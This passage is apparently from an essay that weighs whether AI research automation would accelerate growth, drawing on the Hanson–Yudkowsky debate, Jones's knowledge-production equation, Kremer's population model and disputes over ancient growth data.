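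This account is hard to test because there was only one Industrial Revolution. The historian Robert Allen puts more weight on Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made it worthwhile to invent machines that saved labour. Mokyr could still be right that Europe needed its institutions for invention to continue after the first few machines. If so, growth became much faster because people organised knowledge better, not because human brains changed, and better organisation might do the same for AI research. But the telephone, the airliner and the internet also made knowledge far easier to share, and American growth did not speed up. These inventions may have raised growth only enough to offset research becoming harder.

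### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who keeps the gains

Mokyr's scholars published what they found, so their neighbours advanced too. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether gains in AI would spread the same way. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, because a system that understood its own design could immediately use each improvement to find the next, without having to sell or publish anything.

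Hanson replied that the economy as a whole already improves itself because people trade and copy improvements. He imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools and keeps them all for itself. To outgrow the rest of the world, UberTool would have to improve almost everything it uses faster than all its potential suppliers combined. He compared UberTool with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team never progressed faster than the rest of the world, and its best ideas spread widely.

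Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be strongly recursive. The difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, since even a very good thinker may depend on chips, data and software from elsewhere.

They also disagreed about what intelligence is made of. Hanson thought it consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, which AI developers could exchange, so those who shared would beat those who worked alone. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into design and doubted that parts of one AI would fit into another with a different architecture. He pointed out that chimpanzees gained nothing when the ancestors of humans became cleverer. Hanson replied that farming and industry had spread further beyond the people who began them than the earliest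 human advances had.

Shared growth can still be very fast. Hanson thought that machine workers might one day let the world economy double in months or less. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would get there alone, which depends partly on how quickly others can copy it. If the leading system becomes ten times better every year and rivals copy everything six months later, the leader stays about 3.2 times ahead. If the pace rises to a hundredfold a year and copying still takes six months, the lead grows to ten times. Copying can therefore keep the lead from widening while the growth rate is steady, but if growth accelerates, copying has to become faster too.

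### Which limits machine collectives would share

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The researchers consider it plausible that many merely human-level systems, running fast and in parallel, could meet this standard. Such a collective might consist of near-identical copies that constantly share what they learn, which resembles Yudkowsky's picture, or of varied specialists trading in something like a market, which resembles Hanson's. The researchers also expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, which favours Hanson's picture, at least for abilities behind the frontier.

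Training time is the human limit that machines most clearly escape, as Yudkowsky argued against Chollet. An organisation pays to train a system once, however many copies it runs, so each new machine researcher would largely avoid the burden of knowledge. Estimating how much the extra machine labour would raise growth requires the models of automated research.

In Henrich's equation, perfect copying makes α zero, so even a tiny group would never lose a skill. But exact copies that behaved alike would also have a β of zero, so in his model they would keep everything they knew and never improve on it. Real AI systems vary their attempts and can run experiments, so they could improve, but their similarity is still a problem. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more a collective of similar language models can achieve than its members could separately. Human groups benefit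 from specialists with different knowledge, whereas today's AI "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. Most of the gains from AI collectives so far come from doing many things at once.

Machines can communicate more easily than people. A system that can take in several books in seconds is less likely to have the trouble that Fay's plane builders may have had with four designs, and an AI manager could in principle talk to every worker directly. But coordination can still make machines perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team on the same tasks. A team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team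 did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Better models may coordinate better, but they can't divide such tasks.

Checking results is probably a harder limit. The Republic of Letters worked because its members could find one another's mistakes. A machine collective that shares results instantly will also share errors instantly unless something catches them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure general ability above the human level that can also scale as fast as the systems being measured. They warn that self-improvement might stall or reverse without one. AI can help write and run tests, but someone still has to know whether the tests measure the right thing.

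Machine researchers would also be limited by experiments. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would need larger and larger experiments and would have to wait for the results before continuing. Even in research on AI software, where the experiments are computations, copies of a researcher have to share the available chips. If there is only enough computing power for ten large experiments, a thousand copies can choose those ten more carefully but can't run any more.

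## Growth theory: when a feedback loop speeds up and when it does not

Economists have an equation for how much extra researchers speed up progress, and it gives an exact condition for a self-improving process to accelerate. They developed it from a simpler model that does not include researchers.

### Why saving is not enough

In 1956, Robert Solow modelled an economy with a feedback loop, in which machines produce output and people save part of it to make more machines. Suppose each worker's output is the square root of the number of machines he has, and one unit of output makes one machine. People save 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out every year.

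| Machines per worker | Output | Saved | Worn out | Growth in machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15 per cent |
| 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5 per cent |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.7 per cent |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |

Growth ends at 16 machines, where all the saving goes into replacing worn-out machines. If people saved 40 per cent instead, growth would end at 64 machines and an output of 8. Saving more makes them richer, but only up to a new limit. Charles Jones (2019) writes in *Paul Romer* that accumulating objects runs into diminishing returns and cannot sustain exponential growth by itself. In Solow's model, lasting growth has to come from improvements in technology, which he took as given.

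The loop would sustain growth forever if each extra machine added as much output as the one before. Suppose each machine produces enough output in a year to buy 0.35 of a new machine. Saving 20 per cent of output then buys new machines equal to 7 per cent of the existing stock each year. If 5 per cent of the stock wears out and has to be replaced, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. The assumption is hard to believe about machines, since a typist with a hundred computers doesn't type a hundred times as much. But models of knowledge in the 1980s and 1990s reused the same mathematics, and there the assumption is less implausible.

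### Ideas that everyone can use

Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for explaining growth through ideas. His 1990 paper, *Endogenous Technological Change*, starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at the same time. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers would double production without any more design work. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage from twice the inputs.

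Income per person depends on the number of machines per person, because machines have to be shared out, but it depends on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use the same idea. More researchers can therefore make everyone richer, even if each researcher finds no more ideas than before.

In Romer's model, the growth rate itself is proportional to research effort. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 per cent a year, two million produce 4 per cent for as long as they keep working. Romer measured research effort by people's education and training rather than their number, so in his model a larger stock of skills guarantees faster growth, but a large population doesn't.

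*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) rejected this prediction because research effort in the industrial countries had grown enormously without a comparable rise in their growth rates. Jones kept Romer's account of why ideas matter but changed the equation for how research produces them.

### Jones's equation

Jones's equation for the production of knowledge is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

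Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is how much it rises in a year, and L is research effort. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace but does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of discovery rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries in a year. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields only 41 per cent more discoveries, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

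The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new research. When φ is positive, researchers discover more as knowledge grows, as when better microscopes help biologists. When it is negative, they discover less, because the easy discoveries have already been made. When it is zero, the two effects cancel out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). With research effort fixed, φ is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to the level already reached, so the earlier rule applies. The growth rate falls over time if φ is below 1, rises if φ is above 1, and stays constant if φ equals 1, as in Romer's model.

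Growth can slow down even though knowledge helps to produce knowledge. At φ = 0.5, the same number of researchers makes twice as many discoveries a year once the stock of knowledge has quadrupled, so the stock's growth rate has halved. Examples of technology helping to make better technology show only that φ is above 0, which is not enough to predict acceleration.

Now suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate n. Growth in knowledge can stay constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), so that the extra effort makes up for the extra difficulty. L^λ grows at the rate λn. If knowledge grows at the rate g, A^(1−φ) grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

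g = λn / (1−φ)

The ratio λ/(1−φ) is r, the returns to research. With λ = 1 and φ = −1, for example, r is one half.

The economy reaches this rate without fine-tuning. If knowledge grows faster than rn, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows. If knowledge grows more slowly than rn, effort rises faster than difficulty and growth speeds up. Any φ below 1 therefore eventually leads to steady growth, provided that research effort keeps growing exponentially.

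A one-off increase in research effort has only a temporary effect on growth. If r is one half and a country permanently has twice as many researchers as it would otherwise have had, its knowledge ends up 41 per cent higher, but its growth rate returns to where it was. That return can take a very long time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers an economy growing by 2 per cent a year whose long-run rate is 1 per cent. Its growth rate falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years if φ is −2, roughly his figure for the whole American economy, and in 203 years if φ is 0.8, his figure for computer chips. When φ is close to 1, even a century of data may not be enough to tell a temporary boost from a permanent change.

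### Closing the loop

So far, the researchers have come from outside the loop. People can't manufacture more people when output rises, but they can buy more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do research. The number of machines grows with output, and output grows with knowledge, so research effort becomes proportional to A. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives

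dA/dt = c · A^(λ+φ)

where c is a new constant. The growth rate is now c · A^(λ+φ−1), which rises over time if λ + φ is above 1. That is the same as saying that λ is greater than 1−φ, or that r is greater than 1. In words, doubling knowledge doubles the number of researchers, and growth accelerates if twice as many researchers eventually more than double knowledge.

The table shows what this does to doubling times. In every row λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 10 years.

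| r | φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 years | 7.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 28 years |
| 1 | 0 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 years |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10 years | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 310 years |

At r = 2, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of knowledge raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.41 and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the total time stays below 10/(1 − 0.707), or about 34 years, however many doublings there are, so the path has a finite-time singularity. φ is 0.5, as in the earlier example where growth slowed down, so research gets harder at the same rate in both cases. Growth speeds up here only because the feedback loop now also adds researchers.

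At r = 0.5, λ + φ is 0, so knowledge rises by the same amount every year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The square-root rule in Chollet's simulation implied the same linear growth for a self-improving AI. His pool of discoveries behaves like Jones's equation with φ = −1 until the pool begins to run out.

A loop that is too weak to accelerate can still raise the growth rate. Suppose that population grows by 1 per cent a year and r is 0.5. Knowledge then grows by 0.5 per cent a year if research effort rises only with population, and by a steady 1 per cent if research effort also rises with knowledge.

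Values of r close to 1 also give similar paths for a long time. If knowledge takes 10 years to double the first time, a thousandfold rise takes about 145 years at r = 0.9, 100 years at r = 1, 77 years at r = 1.1 and 33 years at r = 2. At r = 1.1, the equation reaches a singularity after about 164 years, but no real process has to keep the same r for that long. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any real system, for instance as it approaches a physical limit. Acceleration would then be the early part of an S-shaped curve. How far r is above 1 and how long it stays there therefore matter more than whether it is above 1 today.

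### Food, people and ideas

Human societies had a closed loop of this kind long before AI existed. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food becomes scarce. If he was right about economies up to his time, better farming increased the population but left the standard of living about the same in the long run.

Michael Kremer's 1993 model assumes that technology determines how many people the land can feed, and that more people make more discoveries. In its simplest version, each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and each invention raises technology by the same percentage. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. Since technology limits population, the growth rate of population is also proportional to population. This leads to a singularity, meaning that population in the model becomes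 infinite in a finite time.

That simple version generously sets both λ and φ to 1, but the loop can accelerate with much lower values. Suppose that doubling the number of farmers on the same land raises the harvest by only 59 per cent. Technology then has to improve by 26 per cent to feed everyone as well as before. If the extra people eventually improve it by more than that, there is food for the population to grow further, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. A 26 per cent improvement from a doubling of effort corresponds to an r of one third, so in this example the loop accelerates whenever r is above one third, instead of 1. The threshold is lower because population responds so strongly to technology, with a doubling of technology allowing the same land to feed eight times as many people.

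The condition that r must exceed 1 therefore applies only when research effort rises in proportion to knowledge. Davidson and colleagues recover a threshold of 1 for human history by counting food as the output. They argue that over the very long run, twice as many people produced more than twice as much food, because some of them found better ways to farm. By their figures, population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Several studies have used ancient data to test whether the model explains this acceleration.

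Falling birth rates broke the feedback loop. As people in industrial countries became richer, they began to have fewer children, so better technology raised incomes without a matching rise in population. Research effort no longer depended on knowledge in the way Kremer's model requires. It kept growing for other reasons, which in Jones's equation leads to steady growth at the rate rn. If population stops growing and the share of people who do research stops rising, n falls to zero and growth gradually stops.

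The theory can thus explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed with the same values of λ and φ, without assuming that research suddenly became harder. This is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that 150 years of steady growth are a good guide to machine researchers, because output can buy more of them. The conclusion still depends on r, and the usual estimate for the modern economy is only about one third. Higher output per person no longer leads to a larger population as it did in Malthus's model, so the easier threshold in the farming example doesn't apply.

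### When ideas multiply faster than anyone can test them

In Jones's equation, φ is a number to estimate, and the equation doesn't explain where it comes from. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, tried to derive the production of ideas from the way people combine old ones. Thomas Edison, for instance, combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found one that worked as a filament. Inventors could then combine the light bulb with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

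The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 possible pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are useful, inventors who test them all gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make about 6,000 untried pairs, which yield about 60 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds, but by the fifth round there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, and by the sixth there are 153 million.

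The number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so the elasticity of new ideas to existing ones is about 2 as long as inventors can test everything. In the example, each test costs $1 million, so the whole American output of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. The fifth round would take less than a tenth of that output, but the sixth would take more than all of it. From then on, growth depends on how much the economy can spend on testing, not on the number of possible ideas. If each useful idea brings in enough income to pay for a fixed number of further tests, growth becomes steady. Weitzman concludes that growth is limited less by the ability to produce new ideas than by the ability to turn the many possible ones into something usable.

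This is a second way for a self-improving process to accelerate for a long time and then become steady, without any change in birth rates. It also suggests that faster machines would have to reduce the resources needed to test new combinations, because only proposing more would add to a list that is already far too long.

The steady phase depends on the assumption that a constant share of combinations is useful. If combining ideas gets harder as they become more complicated, growth can stop, and if it gets easier, the model can produce a singularity. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, instead assumes that ideas differ in quality. The essay gives an example in which the quality of each new combination is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Inventors have to try about six combinations to improve on a technology with a quality of 1, but more than 3 million to improve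 on one with a quality of 5. The number of possible combinations also grows very quickly, and under a range of common probability distributions this offsets the growing difficulty of finding a better one, leaving steady exponential growth.

In Jones's version, however, inventors can look through all the possible combinations without using any resources, and need resources only to research the promising ones. If looking through combinations also took resources, and those resources grew exponentially, progress would slow down because the number of combinations grows even faster. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose model the essay also describes, think that no mind could keep up for long. 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations of any size as there are atoms in the observable universe. They expect AI to extend the search for a while but not to remove the limit. Their argument applies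 strongly to exhaustive search, but less to researchers who use theory to rule out most combinations without looking at them, as people already do.

### The knife-edge objection

Romer's model gives steady growth from a fixed number of researchers only because φ is exactly 1. If φ were 0.9, growth would slow by a quarter as knowledge rose seventeen-fold, which is how much American output per person rose after 1870. If φ were 1.1, growth would speed up by a third over the same rise. Critics therefore say that Romer assumed the steady growth he set out to explain. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers have found φ to be well below 1 in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors.

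Jones avoids this by letting φ take any value below 1, but his model then requires research effort to grow at a steady percentage rate for ever. Better education can't sustain that growth. In his 2021 review, Jones notes that if each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years of schooling give a large but one-time gain. For education to keep growth going by itself, a child whose parents had learned twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour at school. A rising share of people in research can't sustain it either, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent.

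The remaining model, population growth, also needs an exact proportion, because births must rise in step with the number of people. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, whatever its cause, and that reproduction is naturally proportional, as when one cell becomes two and two become four. This is a better reason for exact proportionality than anyone has given for ideas. It explains why population grows exponentially at a given birth rate, but it doesn't explain why the birth rate should stay the same, and in rich countries it has not.

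Other economists accept a φ of 1 and look for something that stops a growing number of researchers from speeding up growth. One proposal is that the number of products grows with the population, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones doubts this, because research has been getting harder within individual products and firms as well.

Alternatively, research may hardly benefit from extra people beyond a certain point, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. The growth rate then has a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek note that automating research would bring the economy to this ceiling sooner but would not make growth explosive, unless better technology also raised the ceiling. In a third group of models, commercial incentives limit growth. A firm profits from an invention only until someone makes a better one, so if inventions came faster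 and faster, nobody would expect to earn enough to pay for the next. This limit would presumably be weaker for a company that uses its discoveries itself and doesn't need to sell them.

Past growth rates do little to separate these explanations from Jones's because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, the standard estimates measure only the ratio of λ to 1−φ. A ratio of one third could mean that researchers work well in parallel on problems that get harder quickly, or that extra researchers add almost nothing on problems that hardly get harder. If the second is true, a sudden hundredfold increase in machine researchers would barely change the pace of discovery for many years.

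## What data from the distant past show

Growth has sped up over the longest periods anyone has tried to measure. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) collects estimates of world population going back a million years. In these estimates, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by about 0.04 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Population is a fair stand-in for output for most of this time, if Malthus was right that extra output mostly fed more people.

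Almost everyone agrees that growth sped up, but they disagree about whether it rose continuously with population or jumped a few times for other reasons. If more minds made growth faster, machine minds might do so again. We could infer much less about the effect of machines from a few jumps that each had a separate cause.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960, three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They supposed that people, unlike most animals, gain from being numerous, because they can communicate and work together. Population growth should then rise with population. Their best fit was roughly

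population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

On this curve, population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until then. Kremer presumes the three were joking about the date, but their curve missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. It also stayed accurate for decades, as the table shows.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
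|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break from the trend at around 2000.

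The slowdown appeared much earlier in the growth rate. On Kremer's figures, population growth peaked at 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, then fell to 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, by which time the curve required about 2.4 per cent. The acceleration had stopped within about ten years of the paper's publication. The total took another twenty-odd years to fall below the curve because it had started above it. A check on whether a process is still accelerating should therefore include its growth rate as well as its level.

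The blog post attributes the failure to a missing limit on resources. That explanation fits the evidence poorly, because birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was most plentiful. Kremer attributes the failure to rising incomes, which led people to have fewer children.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He added three estimates for earlier dates by another author and United Nations figures for the twentieth century. He then compared the population growth rate in each of the resulting 37 periods with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, so growth was roughly proportional to population, as his simplest model predicts. If technology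 had improved at a constant pace regardless of population, there would have been no relationship.

Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, but that figure is less impressive than it sounds. Growth did not exceed 0.6 per cent a year in any period before 1875, while in the eight periods after 1900 it ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. A line drawn through a cluster near zero and eight modern points will fit well almost regardless of the pattern within the cluster. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, which reduces the influence of the modern ones, the share fell to 62 per cent. But the relationship remained when he dropped everything before 200 BC, and when he used three other sets of population estimates.

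Kremer's second test does not depend on ancient growth rates. To test whether more people produce more ideas, he compared regions that had no contact, because a small country in contact with others can use their ideas. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If all five began with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the largest region would have had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

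| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

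This is probably the best evidence that population size affected growth before industry existed. But it covers only five cases, and the larger regions had other advantages, such as more domesticable plants and animals. Kremer's simple model also gets the size of the effect wrong. It matches the Old World's population density only if each person contributes about six times as much to growth as his first test suggests. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. He suggests several possible reasons, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC.

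### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998) describes the same history without continuous acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, he argues that the world economy usually grows at a constant percentage rate and very occasionally switches to a much faster one. He used the world output series that DeLong (1998) built from Kremer's population figures in *Estimating World GDP*, but replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones. His preferred version has three eras.

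| Era | Doubling time of output | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent. The best curve of the von Foerster kind had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it is more flexible, with eight adjustable numbers compared with two or three for the other curve.

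Hanson then estimated that another switch might come within a century and that, if it multiplied the growth rate by as much as earlier ones had, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. He based this on two transitions in the human economy and one before it, from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. In a later version of the paper, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, not years.

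His model also predicted that the world around 2020 would be in the middle of a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12 per cent a year. Growth has instead moved away from that rate. Hanson thought that output was doubling every 15 years when he wrote, but it now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

His account of how a switch happens is more useful than the dates. The new way of growing begins in a small part of the economy, which grows at its own rate until it makes up most of the whole. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they outnumbered hunters. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

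Suppose a sector makes up 1 per cent of an economy and doubles every two years, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. At first, the whole economy grows by 3.4 per cent a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Ten years later, the sector makes up a fifth of the economy and total growth is above 10 per cent. A long record of steady total growth therefore doesn't rule out this kind of acceleration.

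### Roodman's model with random shocks

The economist David Roodman noticed a problem with the earlier statistics. Kremer treated each departure from his line as a separate error, but a plague or a burst of invention also changes everything that comes after it. In 2020, in work for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman published a model in which shocks carry forward. Its core is

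growth rate = s · (output)^B

with random disturbances added at every moment. Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 1, growth is proportional to output. Any B above 0 gives accelerating growth and a finite-time singularity.

Roodman put B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. He repeated the estimate while responding to a sceptical review of the evidence, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020). When Roodman restarted the fitted model from 10,000 BC, growth took off before the year 1 in about a quarter of the runs, by Garfinkel's account. In the model, random shocks could therefore have made the Industrial Revolution come much earlier or later than it did.

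Without shocks, the equation reaches infinity after 1/(B × growth rate) years, or about 60 years for an economy growing by 3 per cent a year. Shocks could make the date much earlier or later. Roodman does not offer this as a literal forecast, but he thinks anyone who gives the model even a little weight should take extreme outcomes more seriously.

The past half-century fits the model badly. World output has more than quadrupled since 1970, so under the model the growth rate should have more than doubled, but it has fallen instead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks continuous acceleration explains history better than a few jumps, acknowledges in the same discussion that the slowdown is an unlikely outcome under such a model.

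Roodman observes in his Open Philanthropy post that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks nobody can be sure whether the recent one is different. Kremer gives a good reason to think it is. Earlier dips in population growth came from disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, whereas the recent one came with rising incomes. If so, the slowdown was not due to chance, and a model that treats it as chance will predict a recovery too soon.

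### How much of the data is guesswork

Garfinkel traced the sources of these series and found very little evidence behind them. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book. They nearly double every thousand years, from 7 million people in 4000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a count. Another series that Kremer reprints puts the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, about twelve times as high.

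Estimates of output are even less reliable. World income figures were available only from 1820, so DeLong had to estimate the earlier ones. In his preferred series, he assumed a fixed relation between income per person and population growth. Hanson (2000) says this relation seems valid for the low incomes of roughly 1850 to 1950, but DeLong applied it to a million years. His early output figures are therefore derived from population figures. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in DeLong's data rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but this mostly repeats what Kremer had found.

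For the same reason, agreement between authors is weak evidence. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Angus Maddison, whose historical income figures economists widely use, drew heavily on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for everything before 1500. DeLong cautions that matching other authorities' estimates does not make his own correct.

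Kremer answers that random errors would weaken the pattern he found. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth in the following period looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with high growth, the opposite of his finding. He adds that if the atlas filled gaps by assuming constant growth, it would also hide acceleration. Both points are right, but neither helps if one important date is wrong.

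Whether population growth appears to have sped up after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. Kremer's main series has 170 million people, which makes growth rise from 0.037 per cent a year before that date to 0.073 per cent between then and 1600. Another series in his appendix has 300 million. Substituting that figure into the main series gives growth of about 0.043 per cent before the year 1 and 0.037 per cent after it, so the acceleration disappears. Christiano accepts that errors of this size are plausible and that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 probably can't show acceleration, but he still thinks the comparison over longer periods supports it.

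Archaeologists have also tried to track population by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel thinks these counts show separate surges in different regions, often linked to the start of intensive farming, and conflict slightly with a smooth acceleration. Christiano does not trust the counts because changes in how people live also affect what remains they leave.

### Jumps or continuous acceleration

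Garfinkel argues that the evidence fits a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a trend thousands of years old, but he doesn't claim to have shown that growth came in jumps. When he fitted the accelerating equation only to population figures before 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Those figures are therefore consistent with both steady growth and acceleration nearly as strong as Roodman's estimate for output.

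Garfinkel therefore relies on what historians know about how past economies worked. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Much of China's earlier growth came from new crops and from turning marshes and hillsides into fields, and invention played a smaller part. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, they got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, so the supply of land limited how much energy they had. Garfinkel also points out an odd implication of Kremer's model. If discoveries get even slightly harder over time, hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BC with a population as large as today's should soon have been innovating faster than we do.

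Some of these objections can be answered. Kremer expected countries to differ, because institutions and income affect how much each person discovers, but he thought the differences would average out over thousands of years. Roodman adds that economists count institutions as part of technology, and that more people may mean more societies trying different institutions. Christiano objects that dividing history into separate eras requires more assumptions. He also argues that the growth rate rose over several centuries after 1500, the period with the best data, without settling at a constant level. Garfinkel replies that a single transition could easily take a few hundred years, and that American crops such as maize and potatoes raised population during that period.

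The two views can be combined. A large, connected population may have been necessary for rapid growth but not enough to start it. The isolated regions suggest that it was necessary, since a few thousand Tasmanians would not have invented the steam engine. China had such a population without rapid growth, which suggests that it was not enough. On that reading, adding minds speeds up progress only when other conditions let them work productively, so the past is a less reliable guide to how much a given number of extra minds would add.

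### How the loop broke

The demographic transition ended the acceleration of population growth. In country after country, death rates fell first, so population surged, and birth rates fell later. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Kremer lists several causes, including better opportunities for women, the rising importance of education, and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up when they spend time on children.

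Kremer's fuller model predicts such a transition. In his account, technology improved faster as population grew, but there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Even if every couple raised six children to adulthood, population would triple each generation, which is only about 4 per cent a year. That limit would have constrained the feedback between population and technology even if nobody had wanted fewer children. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person had to rise, and at higher incomes people chose smaller families.

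After the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people, though more people may still have led to more new ideas. Modern data therefore can't show how growth behaves at a high level of technology when both links hold.

Kremer tried to estimate the strength of the link from minds to ideas by combining the two periods. Taking modern productivity growth as 2 per cent a year and population growth as 1 per cent, he obtained a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. This makes the returns to research 2, high enough for rapid acceleration if machines did the research. But he measured the growth of research effort by the growth of the whole population. Effort grew faster than that because a rising share of people became researchers, so his figure for the returns is too high.

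### What would carry over to machine workers

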